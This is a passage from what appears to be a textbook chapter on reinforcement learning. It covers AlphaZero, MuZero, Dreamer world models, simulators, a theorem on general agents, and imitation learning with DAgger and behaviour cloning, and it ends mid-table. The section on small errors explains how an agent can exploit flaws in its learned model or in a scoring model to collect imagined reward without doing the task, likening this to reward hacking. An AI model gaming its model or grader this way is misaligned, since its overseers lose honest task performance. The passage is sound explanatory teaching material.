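- the rules, which the program uses while searching to work out the position after each move, whether the game is over and who has won;
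- encodings of positions and moves based on the rules, such as whether castling is still legal and how each piece can move;
- a neural network whose structure matches the grid of the board;
- the typical number of legal moves, which sets how much randomness to add for exploration;
- a maximum game length, after which a game of chess or shogi counts as a draw.

During training, the program plays against itself as follows:

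1. The network takes the current position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.
2. The program explores 800 lines of play from that position. It prefers moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions and that it has tried less often. The rules supply every new position.
3. It picks a move with a probability proportional to how often the search tried it.
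4. After the game, training shifts the network's probabilities towards the proportions from the search, and its estimates towards the actual result.

Looking ahead finds better moves than the network would suggest alone, and the network then learns to suggest them immediately.

After nine hours of training at chess, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 28 and drawing the rest. It examined 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. The training took 44 million games of self-play, with 5,000 of Google's AI chips generating games and another 64 training the network. Exact rules made this practical, because each game needed only computing time and the search never produced an impossible position. However, the training did not carry over from one kind of game to another. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network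 trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

### What MuZero learned for itself

Few problems outside games come with exact rules. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues replaced the rules in AlphaZero's search with a learned model. In their program, MuZero, one network converts recent observations into a hidden state, a set of numbers with no prescribed meaning. A second network takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. A third outputs move probabilities and an estimated result, as AlphaZero's network does. The search works as before, but on hidden states instead of board positions.

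To train the model, the program feeds it five consecutive moves from a stored game, one at a time. At each step, the program compares the model's predictions with the actual reward, the later result and the move probabilities that the search produced. The hidden state only has to support predictions that matter for choosing a move, so it doesn't have to contain enough information to redraw the board.

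| Knowledge | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Position after an imagined move | Rules | Learned |
| Legal moves in the real position | Rules | Rules |
| Legal moves in imagined positions | Rules | Learned |
| End and result of an imagined game | Rules | Learned |
| Result of a real game | Rules | Rules |
| Encoding of the board | Designers | Designers |

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also learned 57 Atari games from screen images, with a median score of 2,041% on a scale where a human tester scores 100%. The best earlier method had reached 1,921%.

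MuZero's designers still needed to know the rules of the board games. Someone had to program an environment for MuZero to practise in that rejected illegal moves and identified the winner. For chess, the designers also gave the network the last 100 positions, instead of AlphaZero's eight, so that it could predict draws correctly.

In Go, MuZero kept improving with its learned model when it searched for 100 times as long as it had in training, and it did as well as AlphaZero, which had a perfect model. In Atari games, the benefit of longer searches levelled off at about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari model may have been less accurate.

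### Building a simulator and varying it

Nobody can write exact rules for how a rubber fingertip slips on a wet mug, but engineers can write useful approximations. They first describe each object's shape, mass, joints and surfaces, a step called asset modelling. They often replace a complicated shape with a few simple ones so that the simulator can check for collisions many times a second.

Next comes system identification, which means measuring the real objects and adjusting the simulator to match. Suppose a block leaves the gripper at 1 metre per second and slides 0.17 metres before stopping. The friction coefficient is then

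speed² / (2 × gravity × distance) = 1 / (2 × 9.81 × 0.17) ≈ 0.30

A real robot has many such quantities, and several can affect the same measurement, so engineers usually search for the combination of values that best reproduces a set of recorded movements.

The fitted values are never exact, and the real ones change as parts wear or the floor gets dusty. In domain randomisation, the simulator therefore draws new values for each episode. Friction might range from 0.2 to 0.4, and masses, motor strengths and lighting also vary. A policy that works across the whole range is more likely to work on the real robot, provided the real values fall within that range.

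In 2018, OpenAI used randomisation to train Dactyl, a five-fingered robot hand that turns a block to requested orientations, entirely in simulation. On the physical hand, the policy achieved a median of 13 successful turns in a row, compared with 0 for a policy trained without randomisation. Learning the task took about three years of simulated experience without randomisation and about 100 years with it. OpenAI generated those 100 years in 50 hours on 6,144 processor cores and eight graphics processors.

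Differences between the simulator and reality remain a common cause of failure. Policies from the robot training system HARBOR, for example, were less reliable on real robots than in simulation. In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) attributes the gap in robotics to differences in both images and physics, and adds that simulations of scientific processes often diverge from experiments.

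### Dreamer's training loop

Dreamer is a series of agents that learn a world model from experience and practise inside it. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3, which repeats four steps:

1. **Encode.** A network compresses each observation, such as a video frame, into a short code.
2. **Predict.** A second network combines the codes and actions so far to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode will continue. Training compares these predictions with what happened, and also requires the model to reconstruct the original observation.
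3. **Imagine.** Starting from a situation in stored experience, the policy chooses actions and the model predicts their results for 16 steps. The agent doesn't act in the environment during this step.
4. **Improve the policy.** Training makes actions more likely if they led to higher imagined returns than expected.

Meanwhile, the agent uses the current policy in the real environment and adds what happens to its stored experience.

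Sixteen steps are too few for most tasks, so another network, the critic, estimates the reward that would come after them. Suppose an imagined sequence brings no reward but ends in a situation that the critic values at 2. With Dreamer's discount factor of 0.997, that ending is worth about 1.9 at the start of the sequence. The policy can therefore learn to move towards a reward far beyond the 16 steps.

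DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks and outperformed methods that experts had tuned for particular groups of them. In a set of 3D navigation tasks, it did better after 100 million frames than earlier agents had after a billion. Most of its performance depended on learning to reconstruct observations, which requires no labels from a designer. But reconstruction can make the model focus on visually rich details that don't matter for the task, so Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) introduces Dreamer-CDP, a variant that learns its model without reconstructing pixels.

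DreamerV3 is best known for finding diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which requires a long sequence of gathering materials and making tools. It was the first agent to do this without human recordings or a hand-made curriculum. Each agent trained on one graphics processor for nine days, and all of them found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at the game's normal speed.

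DreamerV3 found diamonds during training, but *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that it does so only occasionally, possibly because it lacks long-term memory. DreamerV3's designers also helped the agent by rewarding it for 12 items on the way to the diamond, and they made blocks easier to break because a policy that samples its actions rarely holds a key down for long enough.

### Dreamer 4 and learning from recordings

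A physical robot can't safely act on a half-trained policy for 58 days. For this reason, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained Dreamer 4 to play Minecraft without any practice in the real game (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). It learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of hired players using a mouse and keyboard.

The researchers first trained the world model to predict the video. They then added a policy that copied the players and a network that predicted rewards, using events logged in the recordings to mark when a player had completed one of 20 tasks. Finally, they trained the policy inside the world model. In the test, a fixed sequence of tasks written by the researchers guided the agent towards diamonds.

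In 1,000 hour-long episodes in new worlds, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron one 29% of the time. It found diamonds in 0.7% of episodes. An agent built on Gemma 3, a model trained on far more general data, copied the same players and made an iron pickaxe 11% of the time. Dreamer 4 also did better after practice in imagination than by copying alone, especially on harder items. The diamond result shows that an agent can learn the whole task from recordings, though it rarely succeeds.

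Most of the recordings did not need to include the players' actions. The researchers trained one model with actions for only 100 hours and plain video for the rest, and it predicted the effects of actions better than a model trained with no actions. This improvement was 85% as large as the improvement from including all the actions on one measure of image quality, and equally large on another. If this also holds outside Minecraft, designers could use ordinary video for most of the data, which is far cheaper than recording every movement of a robot.

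### Small errors and imagined rewards

Even an accurate model becomes unreliable over a long sequence. If each prediction is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the probability that 50 predictions in a row are all right is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

A learned world model's errors are rarely independent. After one mistake, the model predicts from a situation that may never occur in reality, where it is more likely to make another. But some mistakes, such as a cloud of the wrong shape, don't matter.

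An agent can also exploit errors in its learned model. Suppose the robot in the five-cell corridor learns a model that is correct except for predicting that a step back from cell 1 leads straight to the goal. In the model, one step forward and one step back returns 10 × 0.99 = 9.9, while walking forward to the goal returns 9.70. The robot will therefore pace between cells 0 and 1 without ever earning a reward. This resembles reward hacking, except that the error is in the model rather than the reward function.

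Even small mistakes of this kind can matter, because optimisation selects for plans that the model overrates. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and a model's estimates of them have random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the plan with the highest estimate will look about 2.5 better than it is. With 10,000 plans, the figure rises to about 3.9, so a more thorough search overestimates its chosen plan by more.

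An agent that keeps acting in the real environment can correct these errors. The corridor robot would try its shortcut, end up in cell 0 and update its model. An agent that learns only from recordings cannot test its model this way, so it needs more protection against the model's errors.

### Short rollouts, ensembles and penalties

Designers can limit the buildup of prediction errors by keeping imagined sequences short and starting each from a real observation. If each step were predicted with 99% accuracy, all 16 of DreamerV3's predictions would be right about 85% of the time. Shorter sequences make the agent rely more on the critic, which may also be wrong. DreamerV3 therefore trains its critic on both real and imagined experience.

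Another method is to train several models, called an ensemble, on the same data, each from a different random start. Their predictions tend to be similar for situations that are common in the data and to differ for unfamiliar ones. The agent can then subtract a penalty from its predicted reward based on how much the predictions differ. Suppose five models predict returns of 10, 2, 10, 2 and 6 for one plan, and 5, 5, 5, 4 and 6 for another. The first plan has the higher average, 6 against 5. Subtracting the standard deviation of the predictions gives about 2.4 for the first and 4.4 for the second, so the agent chooses the second.

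Ensembles miss errors that all their models share, and the models can share errors because they learn from the same data. A large penalty also discourages the agent from doing anything the recordings don't contain, including actions that would work better. Yang notes that methods for learning from fixed data need this kind of pessimism and are often unstable and sensitive to their settings.

Dreamer 4 instead penalises the policy for moving far from the players' behaviour. To keep the model from becoming too optimistic, Hafner and colleagues trained its predictions on a representative sample of play instead of on successful episodes, since a model trained mostly on successes may predict success whatever the agent does. They also hid the current task from the part that predicts the video, because the model might otherwise learn that trees tend to appear when someone has been asked to collect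 wood. To limit how much errors accumulated, they added a little noise to the earlier frames the model used, so that it could tolerate small flaws in its own predictions.

### A theorem about general agents

Many successful agents have no explicit world model, so designers may not need to supply one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, in the sense that its policy contains the information such a model would hold.

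The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which every state can be reached from every other. The agent observes the whole state, receives a goal as an input and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as "reach the door, then open it", or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If δ is 0.1, for example, it must succeed at least 90% as often as a perfect agent.

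Let P be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state. The policy then determines an estimate of P whose error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.07. Longer goals lower this bound. With n still at 101, the bound rises only to 0.1 for an agent that succeeds half as often as a perfect one. The bound is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, the error could be almost 0.005, which is larger than P, so the agent may have learned nothing about such an event.

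The proof extracts the estimate by offering the agent a choice of goals. Suppose pushing a stiff door opens it 70% of the time:

1. Give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. Over 100 separate pushes, the door must open at most r times, or it must open more than r times.
2. Read from the policy which of the two the agent would pursue.
3. Repeat with r going from 0 to 100. At 60, a good agent pursues "more than 60". At 80, it pursues "at most 80".
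4. Find the value of r at which it switches. A perfect agent switches at 70, which gives an estimate of about 0.7.

The person asking never has to see the door. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, so the bound depends on δ.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the estimates still improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. In this test, the estimates depended on good average performance rather than success at every goal.

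### Optional to write, harder to avoid learning

The theorem doesn't apply to every agent. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the probabilities can be recovered from an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to open the door, but not how likely that action is to work. An agent with a single task can also manage with little knowledge of its world. The corridor robot's policy is to go forward everywhere, so we can't learn from it what stepping back would do.

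The theorem also doesn't cover environments that the agent observes only partly, which include most environments in robotics. It shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

The proof doesn't show that an agent needs an accurate model to do ordinary chores well. It requires the agent to succeed at only a small set of goals, but those goals are arguably close to direct questions about probability. An agent that can choose correctly between "at most 70" and "more than 70" openings already has information about how often the door opens. A useful household robot might never face such a choice.

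Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free route to general agents, and that this favours building explicit models. The first conclusion follows if "general" is defined as it is in the theorem. The second has less support, because the theorem doesn't compare how quickly agents with and without explicit models learn the same information. A sufficiently general agent must acquire the knowledge in a world model somehow, but the designer doesn't have to supply it.

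Holtman (2021), in *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures*, argues that all reinforcement learners automatically build some kind of predictive world model. This is true only in a loose sense, because a Q-learning table predicts future rewards but may not contain enough information to predict the next state. Holtman also argues that a model designers can edit would be useful because a regulator could require a powerful AI system to use a deliberately incorrect one as a safety measure.

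### Generated worlds and expensive practice

By 2026, several companies were building models that generate whole interactive worlds. *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) describes Overworld, a startup whose video game scenes adapt as a character moves through them. The article also reports that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li distinguishes renderers, which make a world look right, from simulators, which reproduce its physical structure, and planners, which predict what an agent should do. Renderers are the most commercially viable, but Li warns that they can't be trusted to teach robots much.

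Hafner and colleagues measured this difference by asking a person to complete 16 tasks inside several generated versions of Minecraft, using a mouse and keyboard. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4's world model and five in the large version of Oasis, an earlier model. When the player placed a few blocks of a wall in Oasis, the model would add a large structure that the player hadn't built, so an agent practising there could wrongly learn that placing a few blocks is enough to complete a building.

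Dreamer 4's model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change without cause. Ding's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning*, addresses the short context by adding memory to video world models.

Yang argues that learned world models are most useful where real actions take a long time. A robot moves in real time, training a machine learning model can take days, and a scientific experiment can take months. Slow feedback also makes training unstable, because the policy may have changed many times before a result arrives. If each update makes an action 2% more likely, 100 updates make it about seven times as likely. The algorithm must then correct for the large difference between the policy that chose the action and the current one.

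Yang proposes that agents practice mostly in a learned model and act in the real world only occasionally, to test the policy and collect data that improves both the agent and the model. The model would predict rewards and costs as well as what happens next, and would generate realistic tasks. In the WorldGym system, for example, image-editing tools create new tasks by adding objects to a robot's scene. For agents that use computers, practicing in a learned copy of the internet would also prevent a half-trained policy from spending money from a real account.

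The proposal reduces the number of real trials but adds sources of error. In robotics, researchers often combine a video model that predicts what an action will do with a vision-language model that scores the result. If the scoring model confuses the correct drawer with the wrong one, as Robometer did, an agent in a generated world could exploit both that mistake and any false prediction about how drawers open.

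## Collecting demonstrations and learning to copy them

Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft from demonstrations by hired players. Demonstrations suit tasks that people find easier to do than to describe in a reward function. But they take a lot of human time to make, and a policy that copies them almost perfectly can still fail once it acts on its own.

### Ways of recording a demonstration

Most robot demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and the commands. *Single-Controller Teleoperation and Multimodal Dataset Generation for a Mobile Manipulator* (2026) describes the usual controllers: a smartphone, a small copy of the robot's arm that the operator moves, or a virtual-reality headset that shows the operator the robot's view.

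A person can also guide the robot through the task by hand. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes KineDex, a system in which the operator's fingers move the robot's fingers directly. On two tasks, KineDex collected data more than twice as fast as teleoperation. It also records touch. Recordings from teleoperation leave out much of how people use contact, because remote operators never touch the objects.

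For computer tasks, software can record the screen along with every key press and mouse movement. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) hired contractors to play Minecraft as they normally would and recorded them this way for *Video PreTraining (VPT)*. Free play covers many situations, but little of it shows any one task from start to finish.

The web has far more video of people playing, but without any record of which keys they pressed. Baker and colleagues filled in the missing actions with an inverse dynamics model, a network that estimates each action from the frames before and after it. Seeing the later frames makes this much easier than predicting what a player will do next. If the inventory opens in the next frame, the player must have just pressed the inventory key. After training on 1,962 hours of contractors' play, the model identified 90.6% of key presses correctly in recordings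 it had not seen. The researchers then found about 270,000 hours of web video and kept the 70,000 that showed the right version of the game without logos or players' faces on top. They used the model to label the actions in these videos and trained a policy to copy them.

### What large datasets took to make

*DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) collected demonstrations with a robot arm in homes, offices and laboratories on three continents. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) released ABC-130K, a set of demonstrations in which two cheap arms fold clothes, tie bags and take credit cards out of wallets. In *COBALT* (2026), beginners controlled simulated robots over the internet with ordinary devices such as phones.

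| Dataset | Hours | Demonstrations | People and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | 350 | 76,000 | 50 people and 18 robots at 13 institutions, over 12 months |
| AgiBot World | 2,976 | Over 1 million | 100 robots, of a type that costs about $30,000 |
| ABC-130K | 3,553 | 134,806 | Two-armed stations that cost $8,000 each |
| COBALT | Over 50 | Over 7,500 | Over 50 beginners in nine countries, over five days |

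At that price, the robots behind AgiBot World would have cost about $3 million, excluding operators' pay. DROID's collectors recorded an average of seven hours each in a year. They typically moved the robot to a new scene after about 20 minutes of recording, and had to set up and calibrate the cameras again each time. Another 16,000 attempts failed and aren't included in the 76,000.

### Why human effort grows with the data

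*Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) measured how much working time a demonstration takes. Teleoperation required two people and produced about 14 minutes of demonstration, or 38 episodes, per person-hour. At that rate, collecting a dataset as long as ABC-130K would take about 15,000 person-hours, or more than seven person-years of full-time work.

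Better controllers reduce the time per demonstration, but as Park and colleagues point out, twice as many demonstrations still take twice as long. Adding robots doesn't reduce the human time per demonstration, because each robot needs its own operator. To collect more data without adding human hours, designers have to get more than one training example from each minute of human work.

Designers can also generate many demonstrations from a single recording. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) starts from one video of a person doing the task and a scan of the scene, which take about a minute to capture. Software then reconstructs the objects, adds similar ones, plans the robot's movements and generates 2,000 simulated episodes in about two and a half hours. A teleoperator would need two hours to record 150 episodes. But the generated episodes are all based on one person's way of doing the task, so they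 probably add more variety in objects than in technique.

Baker and colleagues' labelling model also reduces the cost of collecting demonstrations. In later tests, they found that about 100 hours of contractors' play, costing about $2,000, would have been enough to train it, whereas recording 70,000 hours of play would have cost millions. This approach works only where people have already posted a lot of video of the task, filmed from a viewpoint the agent can use.

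Park and colleagues hoped that a large enough dataset would eventually produce a policy that needs few demonstrations for each new task, but in 2024 they thought this was far off. Allshire and colleagues found some progress toward it. On four fiddly tasks, such as putting a cap on a pen, policies learned better if they had first trained on other tasks, and more data from those other tasks helped further. Folding a cardboard box still took another ten hours of demonstrations, followed by rounds of human correction.

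### Behaviour cloning and its loss function

Behaviour cloning treats the recordings as a supervised learning problem. Each recorded moment pairs an observation s with the demonstrator's action a, and training adjusts the policy's parameters θ to reduce

L(θ) = −(1/N) × Σ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

where N is the number of recorded moments and π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the policy gives to what the demonstrator did. If this probability is 0.9, the moment adds 0.11 to the sum. If it is 0.1, the moment adds 2.3. No reward appears anywhere in the formula. (Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses the recordings to infer one.)

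For continuous actions, such as joint angles, the simplest loss is the squared distance between the predicted and the demonstrated action. This loss can fail when two different actions are both good. If half of the demonstrators steer left around a box and half steer right, the prediction with the lowest squared error is to drive straight into the box. Many robot policies therefore use a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action step by step and can produce either of the good actions.

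A low loss doesn't guarantee a good policy. Allshire and colleagues found no significant relation between the loss on held-out recordings and success on real robots. In one training run, this loss rose while the robot improved. A simpler measure, the distance between the predicted and recorded movements, did track success. Both measures cover only situations that the demonstrator encountered, and a robot acting on its own encounters others.

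### How small mistakes compound

Suppose a cloned policy errs with probability ε at each step, as long as it is in situations like those in the recordings. A task lasts T steps, and each wrong step costs 1. The chance that the first mistake happens at any particular step is at most ε. After it, the policy may be somewhere the demonstrator never went, with no example of how to get back. In the worst case, every remaining step is wrong too. A first mistake at step 1 then costs T, one at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on, so the expected cost is at most

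ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

Doubling the length of a task can therefore lead to about four times as many wrong steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classical bound as εT², which also grows with the square of T. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this bound allows 10 wrong steps, and the sum above allows about 5. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number would be εT, or 0.1.

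Ross and colleagues saw the effect in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. They trained a policy on a person's driving, and recording more laps didn't reduce how often the kart fell off. The person's laps were nearly identical, and none showed how to recover from a bad position. In Super Mario Bros., the character controlled by the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them.

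### DAgger and its expert on call

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the expert's answers in the situations that the learner gets itself into:

1. The expert does the task, and the first policy learns to copy the recordings.
2. The policy does the task itself, and the program records what it encounters.
3. The expert labels each recorded situation with the right action.
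4. The program adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on everything.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the designer keeps the policy that performs best.

In the racing game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. The kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

The bound for DAgger is uεT plus a constant, where u is the largest loss one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover at once, u is about 1 and the main term in the example is 0.1 instead of 10. If one slip ruins the whole run, as when a robot drops a glass, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The ε in this bound is also a different quantity, because it measures errors in situations the learner reaches. These can be harder to get right than the situations the expert reaches, so the real gap may be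 smaller than a hundredfold.

DAgger needs an expert in every round, and the labelling is unnatural for people. Someone watching a kart veer off the track must say how they would steer, but can't feel the effect of that steering. Some versions of DAgger switch control between the expert and the policy, and *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) reports that constant switching makes the system oscillate, so experts struggle to give useful corrections. In HG-DAgger, another variant, the expert watches, takes over when the situation looks unsafe, and hands control back afterwards.

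Allshire and colleagues used this kind of intervention for the cardboard box. After the ten extra hours of demonstrations, their policy still scored only 24%. It seemed to have learned the order of the folds but couldn't make the small adjustments between them. The operators let it run, took over when it struggled, and recorded an hour to an hour and a half per round. Human control made up about 30% of the first round and 15% of the second, and the researchers credit these corrections with making the task work. Repeating full demonstrations would have spent most of the operators' time on parts the policy could already do.

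Using a program as the expert reduces the human effort required. For Mario, Ross and colleagues used a planner with access to the game's internal state. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies DAgger to language-model agents, with a teacher model in place of the human expert.

### When the quadratic penalty disappears

The classical bound takes ε as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) asked how small the errors become after training on n demonstrations with the logarithmic loss above. Adding the log-probabilities of the actions in a demonstration gives the log-probability that the policy would choose all of them in turn. Minimizing the loss therefore fits the policy to whole runs as well as single steps, and longer runs give the learner more chances to rule out a wrong policy.

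Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner picks from |Π| policies that include the expert's. With n demonstrations, the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run is about log|Π|/n, ignoring constants, regardless of the task's length. For a million policies and 1,380 demonstrations, that is about 1%. Even if every step after a departure is lost, the expected loss is at most about 1 step in a 100-step task and 2 in a 200-step task, so it grows at most linearly with the task's length.

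This requires using the same policy at every step. The quadratic penalty can return if the learner must learn a separate policy for each step, or if the expert acts partly at random. Foster and colleagues also trained policies for a simulated walker and an Atari game on tasks of different lengths, and found that longer tasks were no harder to imitate. They conclude that DAgger has no general advantage under their assumptions, though they accept that it often helps in practice.

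One reason may be that the learner often can't represent the expert's policy, for instance because the expert can see more. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studied learners with only partial observations, on tasks of 50 to 450 steps. Cloning did well on an easy walking task but fell behind on a humanoid and a dog, and its errors grew strongly with task length, more than DAgger's did. Foster and colleagues had found little such growth on similar tasks when the learner could match its expert, so the mismatch probably matters more than a shortage of data.

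Another reason is that experts make mistakes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that the expert sometimes makes mistakes and that the learner must do as well as the expert would without them. If the expert makes a mistake at 5% of steps, only about one 100-step recording in 170 is free of mistakes. They prove that the number of recordings needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If the learner can instead ask the same unreliable expert what to do in situations the learner itself reaches, the number grows only polynomially. In their experiments on arithmetic and school mathematics, language models that asked a noisy teacher clearly beat models that copied its finished answers. With a reliable teacher, the two did about equally well.

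### When continuous actions make it worse

A policy for a board game can choose exactly the expert's move, but a policy that outputs joint angles will always be slightly off. How much this matters depends on whether the next steps shrink the error or enlarge it. If each step enlarges it by 10%, an error of 1 millimetre becomes almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a learner's errors can grow even in systems that look safe, where disturbances die out by themselves and the expert acts smoothly and predictably. In their proof, the learner can't tell from the recordings which of two systems it is in. Corrections that steady one system destabilise the other, so whichever expert the learner copies, it risks making its own errors grow. For some such tasks, any smooth policy that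 picks one action at a time from the current state, without randomness, does exponentially worse when it acts than on the recordings. If the system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from the expert's normal runs can avoid the problem in general.

These are worst cases. The walker in Foster and colleagues' experiment also had continuous actions, but its errors didn't grow with length. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two habits of robotics engineers that the result still helps to explain.

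The first is action chunking, in which the policy plans several actions and carries them out without new observations. Allshire and colleagues' policies plan one second of movement at a time. In a stable system, errors fade during the chunk because the policy isn't reacting to its own deviations. Many robots are stable in this sense because a low-level controller, like the one in the Allegro hand, pulls each joint towards a target.

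In less stable systems, engineers can add random noise to the expert's commands while recording. The noise pushes the expert slightly off course, so the recordings include recoveries. Zhang and colleagues prove that this avoids the exponential growth in errors without querying the expert again, provided the expert can recover from small disturbances. On a simulated cheetah, enough noise worked about as well as DAgger. On a physical robot, someone would have to judge how much noise is safe around people and breakable objects.

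### Copying a correlate instead of a cause

Behaviour cloning learns to rely on whatever predicts the demonstrator's actions, even if it didn't cause them. Researchers call the resulting errors causal confusion. For example, a driver who is braking now will probably still be braking a tenth of a second later, so a policy that receives the previous action as input can match the demonstrations well by repeating that action, without learning to brake for red lights.

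Allshire and colleagues saw a similar problem. To keep movements smooth, they gave their policies the last few actions as input. In one trial the gripper missed a bottle, and the arm carried on to the bin as if it were holding it. The same policy, run without the recent actions, responded to the miss. In the demonstrations, a successful grasp presumably followed nearly every reach, so the recent actions were a good enough guide to what to do next. When folding T-shirts, the policy finished five of ten attempts with four recent actions and eight of ten with one. Ten attempts are too few to be sure of the difference, but the bottle trial makes it plausible that relying on recent actions caused it.

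Corrections can also introduce false clues. The box-folding demonstrations took place inside a white enclosure and the corrections outside it. When the researchers trained the policy on the corrections alone, it learned this difference and performed worse, so they mixed in earlier data and the uncorrected parts of each attempt.

### Demonstrators who disagree or do poor work

Cloning is judged only by how well it matches the demonstrations, so it copies bad technique as readily as good. One remedy is to keep only the best demonstrator's recordings. Allshire and colleagues tried this for T-shirt folding, using only operator 0's recordings, and compared it with keeping every recording and labelling each with its operator. Operator 0 folded quickly and well, while operator 1 took more than three times as long per shirt and folded less neatly.

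| Training data | Instruction at test time | Shirts finished, of 10 | Average score, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All operators, unlabelled | Fold the shirt | 4 | 3.8 |
| Operator 0 only | Fold the shirt | 2 | 3.3 |
| All operators, labelled | Fold like operator 0 | 8 | 4.6 |
| All operators, labelled | Fold like operator 1 | 5 | 4.0 |

Discarding the other operators' demonstrations left only 19.5 hours of data, and the policy did worse than when trained on everything mixed together. With each demonstration labeled by operator, the policy could learn about shirts from everyone and about style from one person. There were again few trials, but the order of the results makes sense, and recording an operator's name takes almost no effort.

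### A body unlike the robot's

In the comparison above, one person-hour of filming people's bare hands produced 214 episodes, against 38 by teleoperation, partly because people work faster with their own hands. But the videos show a hand where the robot's camera will show a gripper, and they contain no motor commands. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* converts each video into a robot episode before training, so the finished policy can use the robot's ordinary camera view. Two earlier methods, EgoMimic and Masquerade, must also mask or draw over the robot's live images to make them resemble the training videos.

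Edited images don't show how hard the person was squeezing. KineDex records touch and force while a person moves the robot's own hand, and its policies succeeded in 74.4% of attempts on tasks that depend on contact. This saves less labour, because each demonstration again needs a robot and a person beside it.

### Demonstrations as a head start for reinforcement learning

A cloned policy rarely does much better than its demonstrators, but reinforcement learning can improve it. The most direct way to combine the two is to clone first, then continue by trial and error. Baker and colleagues did this to train an agent to make a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft, which usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes. The agent used a mouse and keyboard, and collecting a single log meant holding the attack button for 60 steps in a row. An agent that pressed the button at random half the time would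 manage this about once in a billion billion attempts.

An agent that began with a random policy earned almost no reward. A policy trained only to copy web videos could make a crafting table, and after further training to copy selected contractors' play, it could make stone tools. The best agent learned from the web videos, then from videos of the early game, then from 1.3 million ten-minute episodes of reinforcement learning with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made the diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The rates for human players given the same goal were 57%, 15% and 12%.

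The training also penalised the agent for behaving very differently from the cloned policy. Without this penalty, the agent stopped improving after 100,000 episodes and made only the first few items. It had probably forgotten how to use later tools before it got far enough to earn rewards with them.

Demonstrations can also go into a replay buffer, the store of past steps that off-policy methods such as Q-learning train on. Suppose the corridor robot's buffer starts with one recording of a walk to the goal. If the algorithm replays the four steps from last to first and moves each estimate all the way to its new value, one pass gives the correct 10, 9.90, 9.80 and 9.70 before the robot has moved. The recorded steps need rewards as well as actions, so somebody must score them. If a neural network produces the estimates, those for actions that nobody demonstrated may be far too high until the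 robot tries them. Many systems therefore train on a mixture of demonstrations and fresh practice.

### Imitation alone against imitation followed by practice

Reports of such combined training often give only the final result, so readers can't tell how much each stage contributed. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) separated the effects of the stages for a small language model that diagnoses faults in AI training jobs. The model learned from 1,200 perfect example answers, from reinforcement learning, or from one followed by the other. A program graded each of the model's answers from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

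| Training | Hard tasks | Unfamiliar variants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
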